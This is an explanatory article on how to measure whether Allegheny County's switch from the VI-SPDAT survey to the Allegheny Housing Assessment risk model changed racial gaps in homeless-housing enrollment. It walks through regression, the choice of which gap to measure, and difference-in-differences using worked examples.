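# Measuring whether a new scoring algorithm changes racial gaps in service enrollment

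## A new score for a housing waiting list

Public programs often have fewer places than people who qualify, and many agencies use a risk score to decide who comes first. When an agency switches scoring tools, the order of the waiting list changes, and the racial make-up of the people who get a place may change too. Researchers can check by comparing enrollment by race before and after the switch. They want to know whether Black and white clients enroll at more similar rates if the new score ranks them more alike than the old one did.

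Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has unusually good records of such a change. For several years its Department of Human Services (DHS) used an interview survey, the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), to rank homeless people for long-term housing programs. Earlier researchers had alleged that the survey was racially biased. On August 28, 2020, the department switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a statistical model that scores people using records the county already holds. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compares who enrolled before and after the switch.

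The ranking matters because most people on the list will not get a place. About 800 housing units became available in 2019, while staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Single people accounted for roughly 600 of those units and 1,450 of those households.

### From first contact to enrollment

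A single man of 45 who has been sleeping in a Pittsburgh shelter, for example, phones Allegheny Link, the department's call center, or a member of its street team puts him in touch. A worker confirms that he meets the federal definition of homelessness and then assesses him. Until August 2020, the worker used the VI-SPDAT interview. Since then, workers have used AHA, which needs no interview, and in some cases have added a short survey called Alt-AHA. The new system gives a score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk.

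The man's score and circumstances then determine which of three kinds of program he is eligible for. Permanent supportive housing combines a home with intensive services for people with disabling conditions, and has no time limit. Rapid rehousing gives temporary help with rent and with finding a place. Transitional housing, which the county also calls bridge housing, lasts up to about two years. The relevant circumstances are whether he is a veteran, has a disability, is fleeing domestic violence or is chronically homeless. To count as chronically homeless under federal rules, he must have a disability and must have been homeless either for 12 months in a row or in at least four episodes that add up to 12 months within three years.

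He then joins a waiting list. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research group that developed AHA, set out the original scheme in *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). Each list was divided into four priority groups, and when a bed came free, staff were to contact whoever had waited longest in the highest group. Allegheny County DHS now describes a simpler rule, in which the vacancy goes to the person or family with the highest score. Cheng and colleagues report that a client leaves the list if staff cannot reach him for an update every 45 days, unless he is in a shelter or a street outreach program. Allegheny County DHS's earlier *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021) gave the interval as 30 days and reported that clients who missed it went inactive until they called again.

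When a housing provider has an opening, it asks the county for a referral, and a coordinator starts contacting people near the top of the list. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues, 2020), an outside audit that the county commissioned before launch, describes at least three attempts to reach a client in a day. If they all fail, the vacancy passes to the next person, though the client who missed it can still fill a later one. Once the man answers and the coordinator has checked his eligibility again, the referral goes to the provider, which enrolls him and begins case management and housing assistance. He may still have nowhere to live at that point, and he can turn down what the provider finds, or go into hospital or jail before he moves in. The housing study counts enrollment as its outcome.

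Castillo and colleagues found that staff did not follow the exact order of the waiting list, but worked through it in whatever order they could manage. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that strict eligibility criteria limit how far a worker can move a client up or down, and that these workers have considerably less freedom than people who decide on bail or screen reports of child abuse. Allegheny County DHS adds that workers can take a case to a conference with colleagues when the score does not fit what the client has told them, and that the coordinator, not the model, makes the final decision on referrals. These accounts are compatible, because staff have little say over a program's criteria but more over who gets a second assessment, whose case goes to a conference, and how hard anyone looks for a client who does not answer the phone. Providers used to choose their own clients, but since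 the county centralized its intake they have had to accept whomever it refers.

The rules also changed while the old survey was still in use. At first, the department used a client's VI-SPDAT score to steer them toward only one type of program. Families who scored 8 were at the top of the band for rapid rehousing, while those who scored 9 were at the bottom of the band for permanent supportive housing, which had fewer openings. Families who scored 9 to 12 were therefore less likely to get a place than families who scored 8, despite their greater need. In late 2018 the department let the bands overlap. The share of families with an 8 who got a place fell from 48% to 17%, and Allegheny County DHS reports a similar effect for individuals. Any comparison that starts in January 2018 includes this change in its "before" period.

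### How each tool makes its score

The VI-SPDAT is an interview of up to 45 minutes. Among other things, the worker asks whether the client has threatened or tried to harm anyone in the past year, and whether drinking or drug use would make it difficult to stay housed. Each answer has a fixed weight in the score. The vendor set the weights, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics found little information on how it chose them. The score also depends on what people are willing to disclose. When the county checked 342 clients who had spent at least one night in its jail during the previous six months, only 257 (75%) had mentioned a jail stay. Allegheny County DHS explains that many clients play down such histories because they fear that honesty will disqualify them, when it would probably raise their score.

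AHA replaces the questions with records. The county's data warehouse holds information on jail stays, court cases, child welfare referrals, publicly funded health care and earlier use of homeless services. The model draws on these along with age and gender, but not race. To build it, the developers took 5,531 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017 and trained three separate models. Each one estimates the chance of a single event in the 12 months after an assessment:

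- a booking into the county jail
- a mental health inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes
- four or more emergency room visits (the 2020 paper words this as "more than four" in places)

These events stand in for the harm of remaining homeless. The developers would have preferred to predict long-term homelessness, but the records show only whether a person went to a shelter or met an outreach worker, and the models they tried using those records were less accurate. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes a later version that includes homelessness, but the tool that took over in 2020 used the three events above.

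Each of the three models sorts people by predicted risk into 20 equal-sized groups, numbered from 1 for the lowest risk to 20 for the highest. For each event, a person gets 5 points for being in group 20, 4 for groups 18 or 19, 3 for 15 to 17, 2 for 10 to 14, and 1 for 5 to 9. If our man is in group 20 for an inpatient stay, 16 for emergency visits and 7 for jail, he gets 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points out of a possible 15. The developers ranked everyone by total points and divided the ranking into tenths, which gives the AHA score from 1 to 10. A score of 10 places a person in roughly the riskiest tenth of the people used to set the scale; it is not a probability. The developers combined three models because a single model of "any of these events" would have favored people at risk of the most common one, emergency visits.

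The method fails for people with few records. If the man had moved to Pittsburgh last month, the warehouse would hold almost no data about him. Each client therefore has a data quality indicator. For a single adult, it is 1 if the county has had an identification number for him for at least 90 days and 0 otherwise. Workers must use Alt-AHA if the indicator is below 1, if the client moved to the county within the last 90 days or has not lived there consistently, or if the client is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services. They sometimes use it in other cases, and must always record why.

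Alt-AHA is derived from the VI-SPDAT. The developers took 5,059 of the old interviews, dropped 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, and used the same statistical method as before to select the answers that best predicted the same three events. The remaining questions, which department staff reworded to be less distressing, cover topics such as how long the client has been without stable housing and how often they have gone to hospital by ambulance in the past six months. The same points system converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Cheng and colleagues report that the developers calibrated the score so that a 10 on Alt-AHA indicates a similar risk to a 10 on AHA.

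The system produces an AHA score even for clients who take Alt-AHA, and the higher of their two scores, known as the posted score, counts. A short record in the database can mean that a client has had few problems or that records are missing, so a newcomer with serious problems could get a low AHA score simply because those problems happened elsewhere. Using the higher score keeps missing records from lowering his rank if his answers point to more risk. Because a second assessment can raise a client's rank but never lower it, it matters who gets one. The Centre for Social Data Analytics stated the rule for households with children and had single clients with thin records scored by Alt-AHA alone, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe the rule as applying to everyone. Their data cover single adults and support their description, since the posted score was the Alt-AHA score in 370 of 399 Alt-AHA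 assessments and the AHA score in the other 29.

### The housing study

Cheng and colleagues took assessments made between January 1, 2018 and March 29, 2022 from the county's homelessness database and linked them to enrollments in the three kinds of program. Their final dataset has 6,542 assessments. The old survey accounts for 66.1% of them, with 2,176 assessments of Black clients and 2,147 of white clients. The new system accounts for the rest, with 1,141 of Black clients and 1,078 of white clients. Each assessment is counted separately, so a client assessed twice appears twice. The enrollment records seem to stop at the end of the same period, which would leave people assessed in early 2022 with little time to enroll.

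For the years before the switch, the researchers had the VI-SPDAT scores that staff used. They also ran AHA on the old records to give each client a retrospective score, the one the client would have had if the model had existed then. This lets them compare clients from both periods on one scale, even though no worker saw an AHA score in 2018 or 2019.

The researchers excluded three groups: people who were neither Black nor white (3.2% of the data), clients who enrolled in programs that do not require an AHA score, and families and youth households. The last group was the largest, at 36.1% of assessments, and was excluded because the county ranks these households by further criteria that the data do not capture. Leaving them out could well affect the findings on race. Before launch, the Centre for Social Data Analytics simulated how the same beds would be allocated under each tool. Of 415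 beds for single adults and youth, 76 more would have gone to Black clients under AHA than under the VI-SPDAT. Of 192 beds for families, 14 fewer would have gone to Black families. These forecasts assume that staff follow the ranking, but they are a reason not to apply a finding about single adults to families.

The researchers had prior ties to AHA or the county. Rhema Vaithianathan, the last author, led the development of AHA. Alexandra Chouldechova had commented on the methods used to build and validate it, and Cameron Drayton had worked part-time at the department as an intern. All of them had evaluated the county's algorithms before. They disclose these ties, and their agreement with the county let it review the manuscript but not block publication. A developer has an interest in finding that the tool worked, so Vaithianathan's role matters most where a result is favorable to AHA.

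### Rates, gaps and regressions

A made-up example can introduce the few statistical terms the study uses. Suppose that in the year before a switch to a new score, staff assess 100 Black clients and 100 white clients once each, and 20 Black clients and 30 white clients enroll. The enrollment *rate* is the share of assessments that end in enrollment, here 20% and 30%. The racial *gap* is the Black rate minus the white rate, or −10 percentage points. A negative gap means that Black clients enroll less often than white clients.

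A regression fits an equation that predicts an outcome from one or more characteristics. Each characteristic has a *coefficient*, the amount by which the prediction changes when that characteristic goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. Let Enrolled be 1 for a client who enrolls and 0 for one who does not, and let Black be 1 for a Black client and 0 for a white one. The equation that best fits the first year is

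Enrolled = 0.30 − 0.10 × Black

and the coefficient on Black, −0.10, is the gap of 10 points in another form. With two groups and nothing else in the equation, the regression adds nothing to a subtraction. It becomes useful when the researcher also wants to hold age, disability or veteran status fixed.

Now suppose that in the year after the switch, staff assess another 100 clients of each race, and 26 Black and 33 white clients enroll. The gap is −7 points. To describe both years at once, let Post be 1 for assessments after the switch and 0 for those before it:

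Enrolled = 0.30 − 0.10 × Black + 0.03 × Post + 0.03 × (Black × Post)

The last part is an *interaction term*. The product Black × Post equals 1 only for Black clients assessed after the switch, so its coefficient measures how much more their rate rose than the white rate did. The white rate rose by 3 points and the Black rate by 6, so the coefficient is 3 points, which is also the change in the gap, from −10 to −7. Cheng and colleagues use interactions like this, but in a type of regression whose coefficients can't be read directly as percentage points.

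A different 400 clients would have produced somewhat different numbers even if the process had stayed the same. The *standard error* of a coefficient estimates the typical size of that chance variation. For the interaction in the example, it is about 9 percentage points, three times the coefficient. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with values up to about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that range runs from a change of about 14 points against Black clients to one of about 20 points in their favor, so 400 assessments are too few to tell whether the gap changed.

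## Which racial gap to measure

The gap of −10 points in the made-up example comes from comparing all Black clients with all white clients. The same records could give a different answer if the researcher compared only clients with the same score, or only clients who qualify for the same programs. There are four gaps to keep apart:

- The *raw gap* is the gap among everyone whom staff assess, with nothing held fixed.
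- The *gap at equal score* is the gap among clients with the same score. Each score has its own gap, and researchers often average them.
- The *gap at equal score and eligibility* compares clients who also match on the characteristics that decide which programs they can enter, such as chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status.
- The *unwarranted gap* compares Black and white clients with the same true need, whatever score they received. In housing, need could mean the chance of serious harm if a client stays homeless.

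An agency can calculate the raw gap and the two adjusted gaps from its own records. The unwarranted gap is harder to calculate because a score is only an estimate of need, and nobody can observe what would have happened to an enrolled client if they had stayed homeless.

### Equal rates at each score

In Allegheny County before the switch, 14.5% of assessments of Black clients led to enrollment, compared with 17.6% for white clients. This raw gap of −3.1 percentage points would be unlikely if the underlying rates were equal (p = 0.006). But when Cheng and colleagues plotted enrollment against VI-SPDAT score, Black and white clients with the same score enrolled at similar rates. White clients enrolled at a higher rate overall because they had higher scores (an average of 8.4, compared with 7.5, on a scale that runs up to 16), and people with higher scores were more likely to enroll.

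A toy table shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that in the first year of the made-up example, the survey gives every client either a high or a low score:

| Score | Black clients | Black clients enrolled | White clients | White clients enrolled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 12 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |
| Low | 80 | 8 (10%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 0 points |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | −10 points |

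Race makes no difference at either score. The whole gap of −10 points arises because 40 white clients but only 20 Black clients have a high score.

Whether that gap is unwarranted depends on the survey's accuracy, which the table doesn't show. If the survey is accurate, twice as many white clients as Black clients have high need, and the unwarranted gap is zero. Suppose instead that 40 clients of each race have high need, and that the survey wrongly gives 20 of the Black ones a low score. Of the 40 high-need Black clients, 12 enroll from the high-score row and 2 (10% of 20) from the low-score row, a rate of 35%. The rate for high-need white clients is 60%, so the gap among high-need clients is −25 points. Among low-need clients it is still zero. Since 40% of clients have high need, the average gap is 0.4 × −25, or −10 points. The enrollment records are identical in both cases, so distinguishing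 them requires evidence about the survey's accuracy.

### Evidence of bias in the VI-SPDAT

*The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat* (Fackler and Cronley, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 communities used the VI-SPDAT before research pointed to racial and gender bias in its scores. Much of that research compares average scores. *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study by Wilkey and colleagues of four local homelessness systems in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. In that study, people of color were 32% less likely than white people to get a high score. Most of the VI-SPDAT's scales also favored problems that white people reported more often, such as sleeping on the street and substance use.

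A difference in average scores could mean that the survey underrates Black clients or that white clients on the list have greater needs. Courtney Cronley's study comes closer to separating these explanations because it looked at women who said trauma or abuse had caused their homelessness. According to Petry and colleagues' summary, a history of trauma predicted a higher score, and Black and white women had similarly raised odds of such a history, but the white women regularly scored higher. The women could still have differed in other needs that the survey covers.

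Another approach is to track what happens to people later. Petry and colleagues' own data cover 11,036 single adults in 16 communities who were sleeping outdoors or in vehicles when staff assessed them and then moved into subsidized housing, in with family or into a place of their own. Within a year, 29.7% were back in the homeless system. Among people with similar survey answers and the same type of housing, the odds of returning were the same for Black and white people (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). If the survey had missed serious problems among Black participants, they would probably have returned more often than white participants who gave similar answers.

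This is only weak evidence in the survey's favor because everyone in the sample had already found somewhere to live, and the risk of losing a home is different from the risk of harm while waiting for one. Petry and colleagues caution that their study is not a formal test of the survey's validity. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the VI-SPDAT is racially biased, but the paper's findings of Black–white bias come from its review of earlier work, not its own data.

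The survey may also be too unreliable to assume that people with the same score have the same need. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* (Brown, Cummings and colleagues, 2018) examined records for 1,495 people and found that total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. People who took the survey more than once often got different scores. In a larger sample, however, Petry and colleagues found that each extra point was associated with 19% higher odds of returning.

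In Allegheny County before the switch, white clients had a higher average VI-SPDAT score than Black clients but a slightly lower average retrospective AHA score (6.3 against 6.5). For the same clients and the same decisions, the racial gap in enrollment was close to zero at equal VI-SPDAT scores, but among people with an AHA score of 9 or 10, white clients enrolled more often. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the VI-SPDAT underestimated Black clients' risk, which follows only if AHA is the better measure of need.

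### How a control can hide a disparity

Researchers hold characteristics fixed because groups can differ in ways that legitimately affect a decision. If a lender considers payment history, a researcher who has no data on it may wrongly infer discrimination from a regression. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Holding fixed something that is itself a source of the disparity is the opposite mistake, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*.

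*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates included variable bias with a US Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The Court held that the rule was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance, even though it found no intent to discriminate. A regression that held education fixed would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, because it would have compared employees with the same diploma status and so left out the harm caused by racial differences in who had a diploma.

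The same problem arises with the VI-SPDAT score. If the survey underrates Black clients, comparing clients with equal survey scores removes the disparity that the survey causes. It could also hide an improvement. Suppose a new tool scores Black clients more accurately and more of them enroll as a result. The raw gap would shrink, but the gap at equal posted scores could be zero both before and after the switch. Holding the posted score fixed suits the narrower question of whether clients of different races fare differently once they have the same place in the ranking.

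### Should the comparison hold eligibility fixed?

Eligibility is a harder case because the rules are not part of either scoring tool. Before the switch, white clients were more likely than Black clients to be chronically homeless (29.8% vs. 25.2%) and to have a disability (95.2% vs. 91.2%), but less likely to be veterans (7.8% vs. 9.1%).

The argument for adjusting is that these characteristics affect which programs a client can enter, whatever their score. A coordinator can't place someone without a disability in housing reserved for people with disabilities, even if that person scores 10. If fewer Black clients qualify, some of the gap could remain whichever tool is used, and it would be wrong to blame the tool for that part. But adjusting won't necessarily shrink the gap. Petry and colleagues cite a study of San Diego County in which veterans established eligibility for permanent housing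 faster and more often than non-veterans, regardless of score. If veterans have a similar advantage in Allegheny County, holding veteran status fixed would make the gap against Black clients look larger.

The argument against comparing only people with the same status is that a lawful rule can still produce a racial disparity. For example, whether a client counts as chronically homeless depends on what staff can establish about disability and past homelessness. If Black clients were less likely to have a diagnosis, or if the records missed more of their earlier episodes, two people with the same history could end up with different statuses, and the comparison would hide the difference. The housing study does not test whether this happens. Jung and colleagues give redlining as a historical example. Lenders refused mortgages in minority neighborhoods, so a regression that held neighborhood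 fixed would find no discrimination, even though lenders discriminated by neighborhood.

Statistics alone can't settle which comparison to make. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, makes this argument about experiments on discrimination. For example, a researcher might show prosecutors the files of a Black suspect and a white suspect. The researcher could place both arrests in the same poor neighborhood, or place each in a neighborhood typical for the suspect's racial group. Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on political candidates and found that Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits were held equal, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity.

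In the housing study, adjusting for eligibility barely changes the estimate. Cheng and colleagues ran a regression on the 6,143 assessments from both periods in which staff did not use Alt-AHA. The regression compares the odds of enrolling, which are the chance of enrolling divided by the chance of not enrolling. With the AHA score held fixed, the odds for Black clients were about 17% lower than for white clients. Adding eligibility, age and gender made the difference 14%, and adding the year and season of the assessment made it 15%. The three coefficients were −0.19, −0.15 and −0.16, with a standard error of about 0.08. The first and last are statistically significant at the 5% level and the middle one is not, but the estimates are too close together to suggest that the gap disappeared and then returned.

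An evaluation should ideally report the racial gap in enrollment both with and without holding eligibility fixed. The gap with eligibility held fixed is more useful for judging the score and the staff who use it, while the other also includes any effect of the eligibility rules.

### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid both kinds of bias, which they call *risk-adjusted regression*. The idea is to hold fixed only the risk that would justify a decision, instead of every characteristic on record. They tried it on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011, where the decision was whether to frisk someone for a weapon. The method has three steps:

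1. Estimate each person's risk from everything on record, including race. Here, risk is the chance that a frisk would turn up a weapon. The researchers trained a model on stops that led to a frisk, then applied it to other stops, whether or not the officer had frisked the person.
2. Compare decisions by race with only this estimated risk held fixed.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if officers had acted on information that is missing from the records.

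Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. Before any adjustment, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. The ratio was about 1.2 with every recorded characteristic held fixed, and about 2 with only risk held fixed.

The raw figure was too low because, by the model's estimate, the white pedestrians were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians). The regression with all the controls gave the lowest figure because it adjusted for factors such as "furtive movements," which officers recorded more often for some groups than others but which were weak predictors of who had a weapon.

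The first step assumes that people officers frisked were no more likely to have a weapon than people with the same records whom they let go. That assumption might fail if officers reacted to something not in the records, such as a nervous answer. In the third step, the researchers therefore supposed there was a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparity remained. Their revised paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, replaces this check with a simpler one based on the average difference between true and estimated risk.

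The method can also account for legitimate considerations other than risk. When Jung and colleagues also controlled for police precinct and type of location, the ratio stayed at 2.0 for Black pedestrians and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians. They warn that each added variable can reintroduce included-variable bias. A housing version of the model would control for chronic homelessness in the same way, which could also reintroduce this bias.

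A regression that holds only the AHA score fixed is close to this method, since AHA estimates risk from records. One difference is that AHA leaves out race. Jung and colleagues include race and gender because a model without them can misestimate risk for a whole group. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overestimates women's risk.

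People of different races with the same score may also have different levels of risk. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, studied roughly 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom courts had scored with a tool called COMPAS. Among defendants rated low risk, re-arrest rates differed by race, but the difference became detectable only after about nine months, so a shorter study would have missed it.

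### Estimating the unwarranted gap

Risk-adjusted regression relies on the records to capture risk well. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, use a method that does not need an accurate risk score for each person. They study child protection in Michigan, where investigators decide whether to place a child in foster care. A child counts as at risk if they would suffer maltreatment when left at home. The researchers want the racial gap in placement among at-risk children and the gap among other children, which they then average:

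Unwarranted gap = (share at risk × gap among at-risk children) + (share not at risk × gap among other children)

Nobody sees what would have happened at home to a child who went into care, so the placement rate among at-risk children can't be calculated exactly. Suppose investigators handle the cases of 1,000 Black children and place 60 of them. Of the 940 who stay at home, 172 are investigated again within six months, which the researchers use as a sign of maltreatment. The number of at-risk children is then between 172, if none of the 60 placed children was at risk, and 232, if all of them were, so the placement rate among at-risk children could be anywhere from 0 to 26% (60 out of 232).

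Baron and colleagues estimate how many children are at risk by looking at investigators who remove almost no one. Regional offices in Michigan assign cases by rotation, so investigators in the same office should get a similar mix of children. If 20% of the Black children seen by the most lenient investigators have a new investigation, then about 20% of all the Black children, or 200 out of 1,000, are at risk. Since 172 of those stayed at home, the other 28 must be among the 60 who went into care. That gives a placement rate of 14% (28 out of 200) for at-risk children and 4% (32 out of 800) for the rest.

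In this example, the same steps for 1,000 white children give 30 placements among 300 at-risk children (10%) and 14 among the other 700 (2%). The racial gap is 4 points among at-risk children and 2 points among the others. A quarter of the children are at risk, so the unwarranted gap is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 points. A positive gap means Black children are removed more often. The raw gap is only 1.6 points (6.0% of Black children against 4.4% of white children), because more of the white children are at risk.

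The method depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment has to be as good as random, so that lenient investigators do not simply get the safer cases.
- An investigator may affect later maltreatment only through the placement decision. This would fail if lenient investigators also arranged more help for families, but Baron and colleagues report that few families take up the services on offer.
- Some investigators must place almost no children. Otherwise the researchers have to guess at what a more lenient investigator would have seen. Foster care placement is rare in Michigan, so the guess does not have to stretch far.
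- A new investigation has to be a fair sign of maltreatment for both races. If people report Black families more readily for the same behavior, it will exaggerate Black children's risk and tend to make the unwarranted gap look too small.

The researchers found that Michigan placed Black children in foster care more often than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. They also found two ways to underestimate this disparity. The first is to use the race recorded by investigators. About 9% of children listed as white in school records, which use self-reported race, and 11% of those listed as Black had a different race in the child protection data. These mismatches hid around 24% of the unwarranted disparity in placement decisions. The housing study uses the race in the county's homelessness database and drops people listed as neither Black nor white, so it could have a similar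 problem.

A study can also start too late in the process. Michigan's hotline staff decide which calls lead to an investigation, and their decisions contributed to the disparity too, so a study of only investigated children misses part of it. The housing data begin with an assessment, so they can't show whether Black and white people were equally likely to get one.

The comparison that Baron and colleagues use is not possible in Allegheny County's housing system. This comparison requires several coordinators who received similar clients by chance, including some who enrolled almost no one, but the county fills vacancies from ranked waiting lists. Cheng and colleagues do not estimate the unwarranted gap. Their closest measure is the racial gap among clients with the same AHA score.

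## What a before-and-after comparison of gaps can show

The simplest check on the new tool is to calculate the raw gap on each side of the switch and see how far it moved. Cheng and colleagues report these enrollment rates:

| | Before the switch | After the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clients | 14.5% | 19.5% | +5.0 points |
| White clients | 17.6% | 23.3% | +5.7 points |
| Gap | −3.1 points | −3.8 points | −0.7 points |

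Enrollment rose in both groups, but by 0.7 points less among Black clients, so the gap widened slightly. This change of −0.7 points, called the *difference-in-differences*, is the same whether one compares the two changes (5.0 − 5.7) or the two gaps (−3.8 minus −3.1). Chance could easily produce a change this small, and comparing the same four rates as ratios or odds can give a different result.

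A regression gives the same number:

Enrolled = 0.176 − 0.031 × Black + 0.057 × Post − 0.007 × (Black × Post)

As in the made-up example with 400 clients, the coefficient on the interaction term is the change in the gap, here −0.007, or −0.7 percentage points. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) note in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that this form of the regression also works when different people appear in each period, so it suits a waiting list that clients keep joining and leaving.

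### When both groups get the new tool

Difference-in-differences usually compares a group that a policy reaches with one that it does not. Roth and colleagues use the example of states that expanded Medicaid and states that did not. The change in insurance coverage in the states that did not expand serves as an estimate of how coverage would have changed in the other states without the expansion. This relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that average coverage would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no state had expanded. It also relies on *no anticipation*, the assumption that the expansion had no effect before it began. If both hold, the difference between the two groups' average changes in coverage is the average effect of the expansion in the states that adopted it.

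Allegheny County switched to the new system for everyone on the same day, so White clients are not an unexposed comparison group. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) describes six published studies with a similar structure, all of which called their method difference-in-differences. One tested whether deaths rose less during China's Great Famine in counties with strong social ties, measured by the density of family genealogy books. The famine reached every county, so the study had no unexposed group.

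To work out what the calculation recovers in such a case, imagine that the county had kept the VI-SPDAT. Each group would then have had some other enrollment rate after August 2020, which nobody can observe. The tool's effect on a group is its actual rate minus that unobserved one. Call the change that would have happened anyway the group's *trend*. Then:

Change in the Black rate = Black trend + effect on Black clients

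Change in the white rate = white trend + effect on white clients

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Difference-in-differences = (Black trend − white trend) + (effect on Black clients − effect on white clients)

Under parallel trends the first bracket is zero, so the comparison gives the difference between the tool's effects on the two groups, but not either effect on its own. Shahn (2023) proves this in a few lines in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group* and doubts that the proof is original. In *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, Shahn and Hatfield (2025) recommend the design for questions of equity, where researchers want to know the difference between groups.

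The county's −0.7 is therefore compatible with very different stories about the tool, depending on the trend that the two groups shared:

| Trend in both groups | Effect on Black clients | Effect on white clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +5.0 | +5.7 | −0.7 |
| +5 points | 0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| +8 points | −3.0 | −2.3 | −0.7 |

A result of zero would be just as ambiguous. It can mean that the algorithm had no effect on either group, helped both equally or harmed both equally. Mealli and Viviens (2026) make this point in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* about policies that also affect people they were not aimed at, where the algebra is the same.

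Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible effects. If the effect on white clients was between −2 and +2 points, Shahn and Hatfield's method puts the effect on Black clients between −2.7 and +1.3. The scarcity of housing suggests a tighter restriction, because a score affects who gets a vacancy without creating more vacancies. If single adults of the two races would together have filled the same number of places under either tool, any gain for one group is a loss for the other. With 1,141 assessments of Black clients and 1,078 of white clients after the switch, a change in the gap of −0.7 points would then mean a loss of about 0.3 points for Black clients and a gain of about 0.4 for white clients. No change in the gap would mean no average effect on either group. Nearly all of the rise in both rates would have come from something other than the tool.

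### A difference between groups is not an effect of race

Even if parallel trends holds and AHA did raise enrollment by 0.7 points less for Black clients, their race may not be the reason. Xu and colleagues distinguish *effect modification*, where an event has different average effects on two groups, from *causal moderation*, where changing the group characteristic would itself change the event's effect. Parallel trends is enough to identify effect modification, but causal moderation requires a stronger, untestable assumption that the groups do not differ in anything else that affects how their outcomes change. In the famine study, for example, richer or better-governed counties might have had both stronger social ties and fewer deaths. Because no one can meaningfully reassign a characteristic like race, Xu and colleagues regard causal moderation by race as an incoherent target and recommend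 estimating effect modification instead.

Researchers can still ask which other characteristics account for the difference. In *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Jiang and colleagues (2022) start from the same identity: the change a policy makes to a gap equals the difference between its effects on the two groups. They apply it to Medicare, the public health insurance that most Americans can get from age 65. By comparing people just below and just above that age, they estimate that eligibility cut the share who could not afford to see a doctor by 7 percentage points among Hispanic Americans and 3 among white Americans, narrowing the gap by 4 points.

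They then split such a change into two parts. One is the change in the gap among people who share a characteristic, such as living in the same region. The other arises because the characteristic is more common in one group than in the other. Almost all of the 4-point narrowing happened within regions, so where Hispanic people live explains little of it. The second part could matter in housing. If AHA favored chronically homeless clients of both races equally, it would help white clients more on average, because 38.6% of them were chronically homeless after the switch, compared with 35.4% of Black clients.

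### Where parallel trends breaks down

The comparison assumes that the two groups' enrollment rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool, even if Black clients started from a lower rate. Shahn calls this assumption "extremely strong and untestable" when the groups are defined by a characteristic like sex or race, though no stronger than the one behind ordinary difference-in-differences.

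Another policy that starts at the same time doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally. For example, extra funding that adds 3 points to each group's rate doesn't change the gap. But if a new program for veterans had opened in August 2020 and raised their enrollment rate by 20 points, it would have added 1.6 points to the Black rate and 1.3 to the white rate, because veterans made up 7.8% of assessments of Black clients after the switch and 6.4% of those of white clients. The resulting 0.3-point narrowing of the gap would be wrongly attributed to AHA.

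Researchers can separate the effects of two such events only if the events reach some people at different times. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024) compares units that have experienced both events with units that have experienced only one so far, assuming that the two effects simply add together. A county could use this method if its offices changed tools on different dates, but not if they all switched at once.

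A change in who comes for assessment causes a different kind of error. In *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, Sant'Anna and Xu (2023) illustrate it with research on whether the file-sharing service Napster reduced music sales. Early internet users tended to be younger and richer than later ones. The later users were less willing to pay for music regardless of Napster, so a comparison that ignores the changing mix exaggerates how much Napster reduced sales. Most standard methods for this kind of data assume that the population stays the same. Sant'Anna and Xu propose estimating the effect both with and without that assumption. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the changing mix is biasing the first, although the estimate without the assumption is less precise.

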